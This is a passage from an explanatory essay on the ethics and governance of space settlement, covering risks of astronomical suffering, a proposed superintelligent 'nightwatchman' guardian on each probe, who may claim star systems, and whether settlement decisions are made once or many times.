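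Even if only a tiny fraction of worlds were terrible, they would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. If one settled system in a million became a place of torment, a galaxy of 100 billion settled systems would contain 100,000 of them. At two billion billion people per system, about 2 × 10²³ people per century would live in misery, 20 trillion times Earth's current population.

People with miserable lives would be only a millionth of the galaxy's population. Someone who thinks a miserable life is 100 times as bad as a happy one is good would consider the galaxy overwhelmingly good, but someone who believes no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would prefer that nobody had settled it. This disagreement is about values, so more evidence about space travel would not settle it.

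Caution may appeal to both supporters and opponents of settlement. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) that nobody should start an effectively irreversible expansion until there are proven ways to limit the suffering it could cause. His restriction would cover self-copying probes, independent colonies able to expand further, and probes that seed distant planets with microbes. Ćirković objects that it is biased to count possible simulations full of suffering without counting happy ones. He also points out that wild animals would go on suffering if humanity stayed home and died out.

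Forethought proposes to prevent the worst outcomes by putting a superintelligent guardian on every probe. This "nightwatchman" would remain the most powerful agent in its star system. It would stop anyone from seizing other people's stars, creating astronomical suffering or building weapons that could destroy the universe, and it would not let any probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. In other matters, the inhabitants would govern themselves. Punishing offenders afterwards would not work, because news of a crime could take millions of years to travel between galaxies.

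The proposal is itself a form of lock-in, as Forethought admits. A bad rule could last indefinitely, and a bug shared by every guardian could endanger every settlement at once. Using many designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only a few narrow rules. Slow settlers could not use guardians unless they eventually built superintelligence.

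### Who may claim the stars

Much of what happens in a settled galaxy would depend on who owned its stars. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that whichever country or company seizes resources first will keep them, a rule it calls "seizers keepers". If star systems are as easy to defend as Ćirković believes, those claims might last forever. An advantage in defence could therefore prevent wars but also make an unfair division of the stars permanent.

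The contest might begin in the solar system, where a country that used a Dyson swarm to capture most of the Sun's light could outgrow all the others without fighting them. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that whoever owns the swarm would control the future.

The United States already has a large lead in reaching space. According to Behind the Black, the American company SpaceX made 168 launches in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and carried over 70 per cent of all payload to orbit. In a November podcast episode from Forethought (2026), the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could raise the US share of launch capacity to about 99 per cent. The United States might then be able to keep its rivals out of space. They also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the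 United States to build that capability but refrain from using it.

An early lead in launch capacity could grow, because the leader would take scarce orbits, improve its robots with practice, and eventually make equipment from material already in space. But rivals could jam or hack satellites, blind them with lasers from the ground, or attack launch sites. The Space Review describes leaked documents about a Russian and Chinese partnership to develop weapons against SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Launch capacity is a real advantage, but it falls far short of giving the leader ownership of the Solar System.

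Forethought suggests delaying large claims to space resources until people have had time to think about how to divide them. Governments could agree to limits that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New treaties could require international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the Solar System. This requirement might meet little resistance now, when hardly anyone expects to need it. Forethought also recommends that major new laws expire unless governments renew them.

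Companies and armed forces both want to move quickly, so long delays may be hard to agree on. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* therefore recommends deciding in advance how to divide property, settle disputes and restrict weapons. *Splitting the Sun equally* proposes giving everyone an equal share of sunlight and leaving other stars unregulated. If ten billion people shared the sunlight, each would get about 1,900 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. The plan would need rules for when new people are born or digital people copy themselves, since copying could otherwise be a way to claim more.

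*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario recommended by the AI Futures Project, includes rules for space. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* praises most of the plan but objects that it would turn wealth differences that predate advanced AI into permanent rights over galaxies. Some people could buy up others' galaxies, leaving a lasting underclass, though its members would be rich by today's standards.

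Goldstein and Salib are less worried about who claims the stars first, because owners can trade, so resources tend to end up with whoever can use them best. Hoarding a resource also gives others a reason to invent a substitute. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, and neither dominates its world market today. Goldstein and Salib think clear, medium-sized property claims work better than collective ownership or dividing everything into tiny shares.

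Their examples do not easily apply to stars. People can invent substitutes for steel or oil, but not for matter and energy in general. The US government had to break up Standard Oil, and no government could easily do that to an immortal owner in a well-defended star system. Even if markets worked as well as Goldstein and Salib expect, trade would benefit people who began with something to sell, so the initial division would still matter.

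### One decision or many

On the fast path, people might have to make most of these choices almost at once. Forethought expects decision-makers to realize that widespread settlement is coming perhaps a few years before it begins. Whoever controlled the first probes could decide what they carried, who owned their destinations and which minds would live there.

On the slow path, settlers who travelled 10 light-years at a time would found a chain of 7,500 colonies on the way to the far edge of the galaxy. The chain would gain a new colony every 2,000 years, and each colony could reject its founders' laws.

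Suppose any decision about how to live has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well. If one group decides for the whole galaxy, there is a 60 per cent chance that every world is good and a 40 per cent chance that every world is bad. If billions of worlds decide independently, about 60 per cent of them will almost certainly be good. The expected share of good worlds is the same, but the slow path makes it very unlikely that all worlds are good or all are bad. It also lets later colonies learn from earlier mistakes, although the race for new stars could push them all in the same bad direction.

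The fast path does not have to settle everything in a few years. Nesov argues that humanity could wait 1,000 years before building superintelligence and still reach most of the stars. People who could maintain such a pause would probably also be good at controlling the other dangers they had created, so waiting might be safer than a fixed hazard rate implies. But an authority strong enough to enforce the pause might be very hard to remove afterwards.
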